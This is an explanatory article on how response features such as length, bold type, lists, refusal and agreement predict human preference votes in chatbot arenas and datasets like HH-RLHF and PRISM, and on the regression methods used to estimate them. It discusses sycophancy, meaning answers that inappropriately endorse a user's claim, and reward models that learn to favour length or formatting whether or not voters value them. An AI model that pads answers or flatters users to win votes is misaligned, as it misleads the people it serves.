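# Which features of chatbot answers predict human preference votes

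## What is a pairwise vote, and which collections of votes have been studied?

In a pairwise vote, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers and researchers use these votes to judge chatbots because for most questions there is no marking scheme. Companies, universities and one government have collected hundreds of thousands of votes to rank the language models behind chatbots and to train new ones.

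A smaller line of research uses existing votes to estimate how well response features predict which answer wins. Response features are measurable properties of an answer, such as its word count or whether it refuses the request. Most of this evidence is observational, meaning that researchers did not change a single property of an answer while keeping the rest the same. A feature can therefore be associated with winning without causing it.

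### From prompt to choice

The largest public source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. More generally, an arena is a public website where users vote between two anonymous models and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. According to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. A visitor who cannot decide can continue the conversation with both models until one seems better. The four voting options are "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it.

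Visitors get no definition of "better." Chiang and colleagues asked only for a comparison because they thought it too hard to hold so many people to one grading scale. They also collected more votes on pairs of models with similar performance, where the outcome was most uncertain, so the data over-represents close contests.

The record of a vote contains the prompt, both answers, the names of the models and the voter's choice, but not the reason for it. One visitor may prefer answer B because it is right and another because it has a neat table, yet their records will be identical. The record also usually omits how strongly the voter preferred the chosen answer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let its paid raters indicate this, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discarded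 the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

The procedure also doesn't require raters to check facts. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to verify much. The raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though one click would have shown this. In *compar:IA*, the team behind the French government's arena of that name (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) suspects that some users vote without reading both answers carefully and go by length, tone or formatting. They add that a model that responds faster may gain from its speed alone. They did not measure how often either happens.

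### Ranking models and training them

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per chatbot.

To train a chatbot on preference votes, developers first build a reward model, which learns from the votes to predict which answer people will choose. It does this by giving each answer a score. In Bai and colleagues' reward model, if one answer scores Δ higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so a gap of 1 means about 73 per cent. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

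Whether a feature causes wins or only accompanies them matters in both uses, though in different ways. Suppose that stronger models write longer answers, and that voters care only about strength. Length would still predict the votes. This is called confounding, where an unmeasured property is related to both the feature and the vote and distorts the estimate of the feature's effect. Someone who adjusted a ranking for length would then underrate the stronger models. A reward model could still learn to favor longer answers. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn a feature even if it has no causal effect on people's choices.

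### Six collections

Two of the collections come from arenas where the voters are unpaid volunteers. By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77 per cent of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) puts the later total at more than 3 million. Compar:IA, which the French Ministry of Culture runs with the state's digital directorate, follows much the same procedure for a mostly French-speaking public. It requires no account and asks for no personal details, so its voters' ages and occupations are unknown, although schools and universities use it widely. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 Compar:IA votes that had a winner. The platform had paired the models at random for 72 per cent of these votes, and the user had picked the pair for 19 per cent. Termignon and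 colleagues caution that people on any arena may be testing the models with short, simple prompts rather than trying to get something done.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (short for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback") comes from far fewer raters. Early in the project, roughly twenty crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data. At each turn of a conversation, a worker saw two answers and chose the one to continue with. Workers who were seeking help chose the more helpful and honest answer. Others were red-teaming, which means trying to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, and they chose the more harmful answer. In the red-teaming data, the rejected answer therefore counts as the better one. Even on this fairly controlled task, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent of the comparisons.

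PRISM contains ratings of individual answers rather than pairwise votes. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people to hold three types of conversation: on any subject, on something that reflected their values, or on something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from 1 to 100. Analysts can then derive pairs from these ratings. Movva and colleagues, for instance, paired the top-rated answer with the bottom-rated one and treated the rest as ties.

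Unlike most collections of votes, PRISM also records people's reasons for their choices. After each conversation, participants rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these reasons with the answers and found that the reasons reflected the qualities people perceived in an answer more than anything measurable in its text, which limits their usefulness.

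Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset because standard ways of collecting preferences miss some of them (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Annotators in five countries each chose one of four answers, and some explained why. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues split these four-way choices into pairs to compare them with Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They suggest that people take on different roles in the three settings. A Chatbot Arena visitor may simply pick a personal favourite, an HH-RLHF worker stands in for the user who wrote the request, and a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. This is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in the answers people chose between, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the role.

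Stanford Human Preferences consists of questions on Reddit and pairs of replies written by people rather than chatbots. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the dataset's makers counted the later comment in a pair as preferred if it ended up with the higher score, since it had had less time to collect upvotes. Movva and colleagues used the second edition of the dataset and kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

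| Collection | Who chooses | Task | Where the answers come from | Size and dates | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers on a public website | Pick the better answer, by any standard | Two anonymous models, from a pool of more than 50 in early 2024 | About 240,000 votes, April 2023 to January 2024; over 3 million by 2025 | Chiang and colleagues; Singh and colleagues |
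| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful and honest answer, or the more harmful one when red-teaming | Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons; published 2022 | Bai and colleagues |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries | Rate up to four answers on a slider | 21 models, under instructions to stay within 50 words | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 rated answers; November to December 2023 | Kirk and colleagues |
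| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Choose one answer of four | One model, prompted for four answers with diverse values | The largest of seven datasets in one 2026 analysis; published 2025 | Movva and colleagues; Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | Reddit users | None; they upvote as usual | Comments by people | 385,000 comparisons from 18 forums in the first edition; published 2022 | *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* |
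| Compar:IA | Volunteers, mostly French-speaking | Pick the preferred answer | Two anonymous models; 116 models in the main analysis | 137,293 decisive French votes, October 2024 to July 2026 | Zilinskas and colleagues |

### What a collection can and cannot show

Before asking what people prefer, one has to ask what the votes could have shown. Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps:

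P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(vote, given the prompt and the answers)

The first two steps determine which differences voters see. A measurable preference is a feature on which the paired answers in a dataset differ, so votes could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the votes, and it depends on the third step.

Votes can show whether people dislike refusals only if some voters choose between an answer that refuses and one that complies. If every prompt in a dataset asked for help with a burglary and both models always declined, people would still vote, and might favor the politer refusal, but even a million such votes could not show whether they dislike refusals. If one model declines and the other helps, and the helpful model wins more often than the other features of its answers would predict, the votes express a preference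 against refusing.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how far the second step can shape a dataset. Both gave annotators the same instruction to start a conversation guided by their values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, at settings that make the wording more random. On subjects such as abortion or religion, the answers differ in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values. Its answers are similar in style but differ in content: one discusses social justice, another gives practical steps, and a third advises a change of mindset. Movva and colleagues think the sampling method probably explains this contrast. Another possible reason is that PRISM's participants also held two other types of conversation, including ones about controversial topics, which presumably bring out more refusals.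 These two types make up more than two thirds of the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed.

Sometimes a narrow range of answer lengths is deliberate. Kirk and colleagues instructed PRISM's models to keep to 50 words because they did not want length to confound the ratings. Answers did not always stay within the limit (the median in the sample of Chen and colleagues is 57 words), but their lengths still vary far less than on an arena. PRISM therefore can't be used to study how people choose between a paragraph and three pages.

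Votes can also mislead about what people want. In Community Alignment, answers that stress environmental sustainability have a predicted chance of winning 34 percentage points lower than answers of the same length that do not. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the annotators were probably voting against answers that went off topic. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75 per cent of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

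### The six features

Most of what researchers have measured falls under six headings: length, structure, tone, refusal, agreement and correctness.

Length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Structure is visible layout, meaning headings, lists, bold type, code blocks and emoji. A program can count both. For example, Zilinskas and colleagues search the raw text for the symbols that produce each kind of formatting, and count only what was on the screen when the user voted.

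Tone covers how formal, warm, humorous or certain an answer sounds. A refusal is an answer that declines to do what the user asked. Labeling either one usually requires reading the answer. With tens of thousands of answers to label, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers shows a feature more. The judge's mistakes make the labels less accurate.

An answer agrees with the user when it endorses something the user has claimed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade agreement on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Much agreement is harmless because the user is right, so they single out inappropriate agreement, which endorses a claim that called for correction or qualification. This is the harmful part of what the field calls sycophancy. Detecting it requires judging both the user's claim and the response. In a first test,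 their LLM judge matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples.

Correctness, meaning whether an answer's claims are true or its solution works, is the hardest of the six features to study from votes because it must be checked against something outside the conversation. Movva and colleagues avoided the problem by removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, from all seven of their datasets. They reasoned that correctness may dominate the vote on such questions, and that their method, which works from numerical summaries of the text, would probably miss it. Their estimates for the other features therefore apply to advice, opinion and conversation, and may not hold where an answer can be plainly wrong.

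## How is the weight of a response feature estimated?

Researchers estimate most feature weights with the same kind of regression that ranks the chatbots. To study features such as length or bold type, they add one weight for each feature to the regression, alongside the chatbots' strength scores.

### From chatbot scores to feature weights

If β stands for a chatbot's strength score in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B is

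P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The formula has the same form as the one for reward models, but it scores chatbots rather than single answers. Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 gives it about 60 per cent. The lead is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. At 60 per cent, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and ln(1.5) is about 0.4. Adding 0.4 to A's score therefore multiplies its odds by about 1.5.

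*Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, uses a table with one row per vote and one column per chatbot. Each row has +1 for the chatbot on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for the others. A regression then finds the chatbot scores that best fit the votes. Only the gaps between scores matter, so arenas can choose any scale. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average rating at 1,000 and multiply each score by 400/ln(10). On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64 per cent chance.

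This kind of ranking suits contests with clear winners, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), but many arena votes are ties. Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had people compare chatbots that AI agents had trained. They count a tie as half a win for each side, and treat a vote of "both are bad" the same way.

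Style control adds the features:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · Δf)

Here Δf is the difference between the two answers in feature f, such as how much longer A's answer is, and γ_f is the feature's weight. Researchers usually divide each difference by its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies across the dataset, so that γ_f gives the effect of a difference of typical size. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 and length has a weight of 0.249, the figure LMSYS reports for Chatbot Arena. If the answers are equally long, A wins 60 per cent of the time. If B's answer is one standard deviation longer, A's lead shrinks to 0.151 and its chance of winning falls to 54 per cent.

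The sum can include any measurable property. For example, Scale AI, a data-labeling company, also adjusts the ranking on its own arena for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

The formula assumes that one score describes a chatbot's strength against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption on Chatbot Arena votes and reports departures from it linked to how similar the two chatbots' answers are. If the same gap in strength means different odds in different pairings, a single feature weight is at best an average over those pairings.

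### Why chatbot identity is in the regression

Suppose one chatbot puts bold type in every answer and wins 70 per cent of its votes because it makes fewer mistakes. A regression with bold type as its only input would give bold type a large positive weight. If the regression also has a column for each chatbot, this chatbot's high win rate goes into its own score. The weight on bold type then depends on how votes change when an answer has more or less of it than is usual for that chatbot.

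Adding chatbot columns can greatly reduce the estimated weight of a feature. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold type went with 29.1 per cent higher win odds without these columns and 11.0 per cent higher odds with them. For average sentence length, the figure fell from 23.7 to 2.3 per cent. Chatbots that write long sentences tended to win, but when the same chatbot wrote longer sentences, its win odds were only slightly higher.

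Chatbot columns remove only stable differences between chatbots. A chatbot may also write longer, better-formatted answers on subjects it knows well. Its score is the same for every prompt, so it cannot account for this variation.

Some studies leave out the columns that identify each chatbot. Movva and colleagues, for example, adjust only for the difference in word count. This matters little in Community Alignment, where all the answers came from one model. On Chatbot Arena, part of the effect they attribute to a feature may come from other qualities of the chatbots that often show it.

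### Counting features and asking a judge

Counting is the simplest way to measure a feature, and anyone can repeat it, but it still involves choices. Huang and colleagues, for example, remove blocks of computer code before they count headings, lists and bold type, because the same symbols can mean something else in code. Counts also don't measure whether the formatting suits the request, so ten bullet points count the same in a recipe as in a letter of condolence.

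LLM judges label features that a program cannot count, such as tone and agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features. For each feature, GPT-4 read the conversation and both answers and decided which answer showed the feature more, or that they were about equal. The researchers coded these labels as +1, −1 or 0 and ran a regression on them, with no columns for the chatbots. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of votes not used to fit it, nearly as many as the roughly 72 per cent predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model that was trained on the same dataset and used the full text.

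A label's meaning depends on the question put to the judge. Sharma and colleagues defined assertive answers as confident, commanding or forceful, and added that such answers "may not adequately express nuance". Their weight for assertiveness could therefore partly reflect oversimplification. Their truthfulness label records which answer GPT-4 considered objectively correct. The researchers checked labels by hand and found that GPT-4 did the task well, but they accept that some may be wrong.

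Definitions of agreement differ too. Sharma and colleagues asked which answer agreed better with the user's stated or implied preferences, biases and beliefs. The judge in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) grades each answer from 0 (contradicts the user's position) to 1 (affirms it), and its instructions exclude politeness and praise that do not endorse the user's claim. An answer that compliments the user and then corrects them could count as agreeable under the first definition but not the second.

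### Discovering features without naming them first

Both approaches can only find features that someone thought to look for. Movva and colleagues built a method that first finds differences between responses and then names them.

The researchers first use a language model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's to get a numerical summary of how the two differ. People can't read this summary, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each summary from a few reusable components. The network has 32 components for the whole dataset and uses about four for any one pair of answers. Because it can use so few at a time, each component tends to represent one recurring difference, such as the use of emoji. A component's value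 is positive if answer A shows the difference more, negative if answer B does, and zero if the component isn't used for that pair. The researchers train a separate network for each dataset and don't use the votes in training.

To name a component, GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers in which the component has a high value and describes how the answers differ. It does this five times with different examples. For each description, a smaller model then reads 300 new pairs and decides which answer in each pair fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these decisions and the component's actual values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, and discard the component if that correlation could easily be due to chance.

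On average, about 20 of the 32 components pass this check, compared with about 13 and 5 for two simpler ways of breaking up the embeddings. Mean fidelity was still only 0.33, so the names are rough. Movva and colleagues recommend using them as a starting point and reading the underlying examples.

Finally, the researchers run a separate logistic regression for each component, predicting the votes from that component and the difference in word count. Each weight therefore controls for length but not for the other components, so when two components often occur together, the same wins can raise both of their weights.

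Movva and colleagues tested how much the components capture by using all of them together to predict votes. They measured success by AUC, the probability that A's predicted chance of winning is higher in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across five datasets, the components had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text.

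| Dataset | AUC, components | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The low score on HH-RLHF is more likely due to the method than to votes that are hard to explain in words, because the labels of Sharma and colleagues nearly matched a reward model on the helpfulness part of the same dataset. The components describe only the answers, not the prompt, and in HH-RLHF a direct answer may be right for one prompt and harmful for another. When Movva and colleagues let their embedding-based predictions depend on the combination of prompt and answer, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only a small part of the gap.

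The researchers also compared the components with the reasons that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. An LLM judge matched the annotator's reason to at least one of the four active components in 60.4 per cent of 5,000 pairs, and to at least one of four random inactive components in 33.3 per cent. The rate for random components shows that the matching was lenient, but the difference is still substantial. The researchers found similar features when they repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a different embedding model, and again with a different random starting point.

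### Converting between units

Studies report their results on several scales:

| Reported figure | Effect on win odds | Chance of winning, if otherwise 50% | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.249 (length; LMSYS) | × 1.28 | 56.2% | One standard deviation of relative difference in length |
| +11% win odds (bold type; Zilinskas and colleagues) | × 1.11 | 52.6% | One standard deviation of raw difference in bold type |
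| Win-rate change of −31 points (refusal; Movva and colleagues) | × 0.53 | About 34.5% | Answers that show the feature more with answers that show it less |
| A gain of 5.56 rating points | × 1.03 | 50.8% | Depends on the study |

Raising e to the power of a weight gives the number by which the odds of winning are multiplied. A weight of 0.249 for length gives e^0.249, or 1.28. Two evenly matched answers have odds of 1, so the longer one's odds rise to 1.28, which is a 56.2 per cent chance of winning (1.28/2.28). The gain in percentage points depends on the starting point. An answer with an 80 per cent chance has odds of 4, which rise to 5.13, or 83.7 per cent.

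The win-rate change is the win rate of the answer that shows the feature more, minus its opponent's win rate. A change of −31 points therefore means that the answer showing the feature more wins about 34.5 per cent of the time and its opponent about 65.5 per cent, not that the win rate falls from 50 per cent to 19.

Rating points use a 400-point scale, on which 5.56 points multiply the odds by 10^(5.56/400), or 1.03. Ratings and weights can be on different scales even within one study. For example, Huang and colleagues' formula multiplies the chatbot scores by ln(10) but not the feature weights.

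Other studies do not use regression. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report an 8.6-point gap for agreement in Chatbot Arena. The winning answer was more validating than the losing one in 28.4 per cent of pairs and less validating in 19.8 per cent, with no difference in the rest. Among pairs that did differ, the more validating answer won 59 per cent of the time, which sounds much stronger than an 8.6-point gap.

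Even after every figure is converted to odds, the figures aren't comparable, because they describe differences of different sizes. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, (A − B)/(A + B), and then standardizes the result. Before standardizing, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. Zilinskas and colleagues use the raw difference, which is 20 tokens in both cases. They warn that their weights cannot be compared numerically with those of LMSYS.

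A standard deviation also depends on the dataset. Suppose length differences have a standard deviation of 200 tokens on an arena and 20 tokens in a dataset with a strict length limit. The same weight per standard deviation would then imply an effect per token ten times as large in the second dataset.

The ranking of a rare feature can depend on whether its effect is measured when it occurs or over the whole dataset. According to Movva and colleagues, refusal comes up in about 16 per cent of Chatbot Arena pairs. If each of those pairs counts as +1 or −1 and the others as 0, the standard deviation is 0.4. A win-rate change of −31 points then works out at roughly −0.26 per standard deviation, almost the same size as the 0.249 for length. This is only a rough conversion, since the components do not take exactly these values. Refusal matters more than length when it occurs, but over the whole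 dataset the two look about equally important.

### Features that share credit

Long answers tend to have more lists, which makes it hard to tell whether voters are rewarding the length or the lists. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 votes, one answer in each pair is longer and one has a list. In 900 of the votes, the longer answer has the list, and it wins 540 times, or 60 per cent. Only the other 100 votes, in which the shorter answer has the list, can separate the effects of the two features.

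Suppose voters care only about length. The longer answer should then win about 60 of the 100, but chance could easily make it 55 or 65. The regression would give these results:

| Wins for the longer answer, out of 100 | Estimated effect of length on win odds | Estimated effect of lists on win odds |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | +35% | +11% |
| 60 | +50% | 0% |
| 65 | +67% | −10% |

In every row, a longer answer with a list has odds of 1.5. The data establish this combined association well, but a change of five votes in either direction is enough to change whether lists appear to help, hurt or do nothing. If the regression left out length, lists would appear to help in all three cases, because the answer with the list wins about 58 per cent of all votes.

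Something similar happens with real votes. When LMSYS included only formatting features, lists had a weight of 0.111, which fell to 0.031 when it added length. Huang and colleagues estimated weights from 795 votes on one set of chatbots and then from 1,096 votes on their successors. The weight on bold type fell from 0.223 to −0.007, and the weight on length rose from 0.169 to 0.394. The uncertainty intervals for the two rounds overlap and the chatbots had changed, so the drop for bold type doesn't show that voters lost interest in it within two weeks.

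Researchers can check whether two features share credit by seeing whether the weight of one tends to fall when the weight of the other rises. Sharma and colleagues found the strongest such trade-off between agreement with beliefs the user stated and agreement with beliefs the user only implied, so they reported the two as one combined feature.

### Properties left out of the regression

More votes would eventually settle how to divide credit between length and lists. They would not help with a property that nobody measured.

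Take another 1,000 invented votes, again with one longer answer in each pair. This time voters care only about correctness. A correct answer beats a wrong one 80 per cent of the time, and if both are right or both are wrong, voters choose at random. Longer answers are more often correct:

| Which answer is correct | Votes | Wins for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 300 | 240 |
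| Only the shorter one | 100 | 20 |
| Both or neither | 600 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 |

The longer answer wins 56 per cent of the time, so a regression that includes length but not correctness would give longer answers 27 per cent higher odds of winning, even though no voter cared about length. Adding correctness to the regression would remove this association, which is also absent among the 600 pairs where correctness makes no difference. Confounding alone could therefore produce an association about as large as the one LMSYS found for length, though this example doesn't show that it did.

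The weight on length could also come out too low, if longer answers contained more errors and voters noticed. LMSYS gives a plausible case where it would come out too high: when a chatbot works through a reasoning question step by step, its answer gets both longer and better.

Adding more features to the regression does not always improve the estimate. A complete answer may need more words, in which case holding length fixed removes some of what voters valued. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that style control may either remove a bias or penalize chatbots for being thorough, and that it is impossible to tell which from the votes.

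To test how much an unmeasured property might affect the weights, Sharma and colleagues removed measured features one at a time, reran the regression and checked how far the other weights moved. Agreement with the user stayed among the strongest predictors each time, though it was not always the strongest. The test is reassuring only if the unmeasured properties matter no more than the removed features.

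A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could show some voters an answer with bold type and others the same answer without it, both paired with the same competing answer. Because the words would be identical, correctness could not explain a difference in the votes. LMSYS calls for such experiments, as do Zilinskas and colleagues.

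## How strongly do length and formatting predict the winner?

In the Chatbot Arena votes of 2024, length predicted the winner far better than formatting did. But in the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed two years later, bold type had a larger weight than length. Much of the difference comes from how the two teams measured length and formatting.

### Chatbot Arena in 2024

Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which asterisks around a phrase make it bold and a dash at the start of a line makes a list item. In August 2024, LMSYS counted the headings, bold phrases and lists in each Chatbot Arena answer, measured its length in tokens, and added these four features to the ranking regression. The weights depended on which features went in together:

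| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 (+28%) | 0.031 (+3%) | 0.024 (+2%) | 0.019 (+2%) |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 (+12%) | 0.044 (+4%) | 0.056 (+6%) |
| Length only | 0.267 (+31%) | – | – | – |

Each percentage is the change in an answer's odds of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead of its rival in that feature. In the regression with all four features, an answer that was this far ahead in lists, headings and bold type at once had only about 8 per cent higher odds of winning.

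The three formatting weights added up to 0.211 when the regression left out length, compared with 0.074 when it included length, so about two thirds of formatting's apparent contribution overlapped with length. Adding formatting to the regression reduced length's weight by only 7 per cent. In these votes, formatted answers seem to have won mainly because they were also longer, or because of something else associated with length. LMSYS gave no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the small weights for headings and bold type differ from zero.

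### Style control since then

Chatbot Arena still controls for style by adding features to a Bradley–Terry model, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In May 2026, the operators began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons between two random chatbots. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, and that a chatbot had an advantage if it came from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. The operators added a term to the regression to correct for each bias.

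The changelog's entries from May to October 2026 contain no new weights for length or formatting. Outsiders could estimate such weights, because the operators have published their ranking code with a worked example of style control, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that the operators also release a fraction of the site's data.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial arena in which people already chatting with one model are offered a second answer from a rival. The answer on the left won 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The remaining votes were losses or ties. These are raw win rates, so they do not separate the effect of length from the strength of the models that write long answers. A gap of 2,000 tokens is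 also very large, well over a thousand words of English.

Scale AI then fitted a regression with a column for each model and three style features: length, the number of Markdown elements, and loading time. It reported the direction of the three weights but not their size. Users preferred answers that were longer, more heavily formatted, and slower to load. The Compar:IA team had suspected that users prefer faster answers. Scale AI thinks users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but accepts that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. Since few people enjoy waiting, slow loading probably predicts wins because it accompanies something else that users like, and the same could be true of length and formatting.

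### Formatting and length in French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues began with five formatting features and 137,113 French votes on 116 models. They then added length and several measures of vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. In 11 per cent of conversations the user continued after voting, and the researchers excluded those later turns.

| Feature | Entered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
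|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% (16.0 to 22.4) | +11.0% (8.8 to 13.6) |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% (3.0 to 12.6) | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% (4.5 to 9.0) | +1.7%, not significant |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%, not significant | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% (5.7 to 10.6) |

The figures are changes in win odds per standard deviation, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, and every regression includes a term for each model. The last column covers fewer votes (127,092) because some answers, many of them too short, had no usable language measures. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop for bold type, because the figure with formatting alone was 20.4 per cent on the same votes.

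Every formatting feature's weight shrank when the other formatting features were added to the regression, and the weight on lists shrank the most. Counting only lists would suggest that they raise the odds of winning by 17 per cent, but in the full regression their weight could be zero. On Chatbot Arena, the weight on lists also largely disappeared once length was included. Emoji, the fifth formatting feature, kept a small positive weight throughout.

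Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether the effect of one formatting feature depends on another, for example whether bold type counts for more in an answer with headings. They tested all ten pairs of features and found no significant interactions after correcting for the number of tests, though they could easily have missed effects of rare combinations.

The weight on bold type persisted (+12.4 per cent) when the researchers used only votes where the platform had paired the models at random. The weight on length fell to 5.0 per cent in those votes, so it is less certain. Compar:IA does not record who cast each vote, so the researchers could not adjust for people who voted many times. If a few people supplied many of the votes, the true margins of error are wider than those in the table.

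Bold type has a much larger weight without a column for each model (29.1 per cent), which makes sense if chatbots have fixed formatting habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found such habits by replacing all the text in each answer with a placeholder, leaving only the formatting. Each chatbot had its own pattern. ChatGPT, for instance, used more elaborate formatting than Claude.

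None of these features makes individual votes easy to predict. The regression with formatting and model identity predicted the right winner for 63.5 per cent of the votes, and adding length and all the language measures raised this to 64.2 per cent. The researchers fitted the regression to these same votes, so accuracy on new votes could be lower.

### Why length leads in one study and bold type in the other

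The two regressions include different features. When Zilinskas and colleagues included only length and the formatting features, length had the largest weight. Its weight shrank when they added the language measures. One of these, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat, so it accounted for some of the association between length and winning. With features closer to those in the LMSYS regression, length would have had the largest weight in both studies.

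The studies also measure length differences in different ways. LMSYS uses a ratio, which gives more weight to differences between short answers. Zilinskas and colleagues use the raw gap in tokens, and the largest raw gaps are between long answers. Length predicted the vote much better among short answers in the French data, where one standard deviation more length went with 44.6 per cent higher odds of winning among answers of below-median length, but only 6.3 per cent among longer answers.

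For bold type, by contrast, the ratio reaches its maximum of 1 whenever only one answer uses it, whether that answer has one bold phrase or twenty. The 2024 weight for bold type therefore mostly reflects whether an answer used it, while the French weight also reflects how much.

The answers also changed. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 public Chatbot Arena votes in *From Lists to Emojis*. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and fewer than 8 per cent of either group contained bold type. The median answer in the French data is 691 tokens long. If the votes behind the 2024 weights resembled the older Arena set, most pairs had no bold type in either answer, so those votes could show little about whether bold type predicts the winner.

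The differences in method and in the answers could produce the reversal even if French voters and Chatbot Arena's visitors had the same tastes. French voters may also care more about bold type.

### Rating answers to the same prompt

PRISM allows a different kind of comparison, because each participant rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 7,978 conversations. Their regression has the form

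rating = α + Σ β_f · x_f + μ + π + error

Here α is a separate constant for each conversation that accounts for everything its answers share, such as a difficult prompt or a generous rater. μ and π do the same for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. For each feature f, x_f is how far the answer is above or below its conversation's average, in standard deviations. The weight β_f is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

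Length had the largest weight of the twelve features, at 5.56 points. Relevance to the prompt, measured by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer, had a weight of 3.69, and lists and headings together had 1.93. These are points on PRISM's slider from 1 to 100, so the formula that converts points on an arena ranking's 400-point scale to win odds does not apply. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so 5.56 points is a modest part of the range.

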